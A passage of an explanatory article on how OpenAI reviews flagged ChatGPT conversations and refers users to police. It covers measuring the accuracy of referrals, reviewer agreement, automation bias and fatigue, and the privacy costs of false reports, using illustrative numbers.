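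Neither number shows how many referrals were right or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. Suppose OpenAI reports that it referred 200 users. If 150 of them were dangerous and it missed 20 others, 75% of its referrals were correct and it found 88% of the dangerous users. If only 10 were dangerous and it missed 300 others, 5% of its referrals were correct and it found 3% of the dangerous users.

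Even with the police file, it is hard to tell whether a referral was correct. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. The other story that OpenAI linked to concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his son. Rijo reports that the authorities held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The arrest may have saved a child's life, but it doesn't prove that the referral was correct.

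Missed cases are even harder to count. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A reassessment could uncover cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed, but not those that the software never flagged.

Investigators could also work backwards from known attacks. The Southport Inquiry, set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, reviewed more than 30 cases in which AI reportedly assisted in mass-casualty attacks. For each case, the provider could disclose whether its software flagged the user, whether anyone read the flag and what they decided. These disclosures would still leave out attackers whose chats nobody found and dangerous people who never acted.

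OpenAI publishes more about child safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day over violence. The child-safety figure is also a count of reports sent, with no error rate.

### How reviewers make mistakes

OpenAI's public description of its review process gives no error rates for reviewers, so the numbers in these examples are invented to show what a provider would have to measure.

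The first problem is disagreement. Say that two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged cases and each recommends 20 referrals, but only 10 of the users are on both lists. The reviewers agree on 980 cases, or 98%, which sounds excellent. But they agree mainly because both dismiss almost everything. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share expected if they had chosen independently. With these numbers p_e is 96.1% and κ is 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each reviewer would leave alone half the people the other would report. The company would make 30 referrals if one recommendation were enough and 10 if it required both.

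Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's verdict without checking it properly. In the earlier staffing example, careful reviewers wrongly confirmed 50 of about 1,000 harmless cases a day. If they accepted the software's verdict in 30% of cases and checked the rest carefully, they would wrongly confirm 335. They would also appear to agree with the software unusually often, which a manager could mistake for accuracy.

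Fatigue can push reviewers the other way, toward dismissing flags without reading them. In the single-check version of the example, fewer than 1% of flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every case unread would be right more than 99% of the time. The provider therefore can't tell from overall accuracy that a tired reviewer has stopped reading cases. It has to measure recall on harmful cases, for instance by planting some with known answers in the queue. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% early in a shift to 80% late in it, the provider would need about 200 planted cases from each period.

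As with layered filters, two reviewers are better than one only if they make different mistakes, so each should read a case before learning the other's verdict or the software's.

### Earlier reporting and the cost to privacy

The argument for earlier reporting is that a chatbot company sees only text, while police may already know, or can easily find out, whether a user owns guns or has threatened someone before. On this view, a reviewer needs to be confident only that someone with more information should look, not that an attack is coming.

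British Columbia claims that a single phone call could have prevented the shooting, but no one can know that, because it depends on what the police would have done and whether it would still have mattered eight months later. According to Tom's Hardware, however, OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2025 allowed the company to share data with authorities to protect the public, though it did not require it to. OpenAI also had her name, email address and approximate location.

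A mistaken report to police can also do serious harm. According to Mint, OpenAI has cited the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. Such a visit may frighten someone who was writing fiction, or make a mental health crisis worse.

Suppose that 1,000 users have written something alarming and five of them will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 20 users to police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, it refers 300, including four. The looser rule reaches two more attackers but also reports 278 more people who would have hurt no one. If a police visit stops an attacker half the time, the looser rule prevents one more attack and leads to 278 more needless visits. Many people would accept that if each visit were a polite conversation at the door, but far fewer would if each meant an arrest. The dispute therefore depends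 as much on what police do with a referral as on the company's threshold.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai, in Futurism, describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that staff read some conversations and may pass them to the police. Anger doesn't measure how many people stopped confiding, but O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. If one in 10,000 of 300 million users stopped asking for help, that would be 30,000 people. Some of those with violent thoughts would presumably move to software that nobody monitors, and the provider would lose the chance to discourage them.

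A company that doesn't call the police can still alert a teenage user's parents. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and in rare cases it notifies them of acute distress after human review. A similar notice about threats to others could work for some families. It would fail if the accounts weren't linked, and it could be dangerous if the parent were the intended victim. Van Rootselaar had presented herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, and her mother was among the first people she killed.

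### When review is more than nominal

One sign of weak human review is that reviewers' recommendations have little effect. Leaders may have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, such as a legal problem the reviewer missed, but they should write the reasons down and the company should count the cases. If leaders rejected 30 of 40 recommended referrals, either the reviewers misunderstand the rule or the leaders are applying a different one.

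Reviewers also need time and evidence. A provider should disclose how long reviewers spend on a case and whether they see the user's earlier chats, linked accounts and the chatbot's replies. The replies matter because the same message from a user can look different depending on whether the chatbot suggested the idea. Anyone who receives a referral should get the replies too. The farmer's lawyer says this didn't happen in Brazil.

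Reviewers can't count mistakes they haven't noticed, so the provider has to measure error rates outside the ordinary review routine. It can plant known cases, give a random sample to a second reviewer, follow up on referrals and read some conversations that the software didn't flag. Appeals reveal some wrongful bans, but not harmful users whom the reviewers cleared.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the harm before it happens. For each confirmed case, the provider can check this by recording what the user had obtained by the time of the decision and whether the user later returned under another name. If users already had usable weapons instructions in 80 of 100 confirmed cases, more accurate reviewers would make little difference, and the provider would need to hold such answers until someone had read the request.
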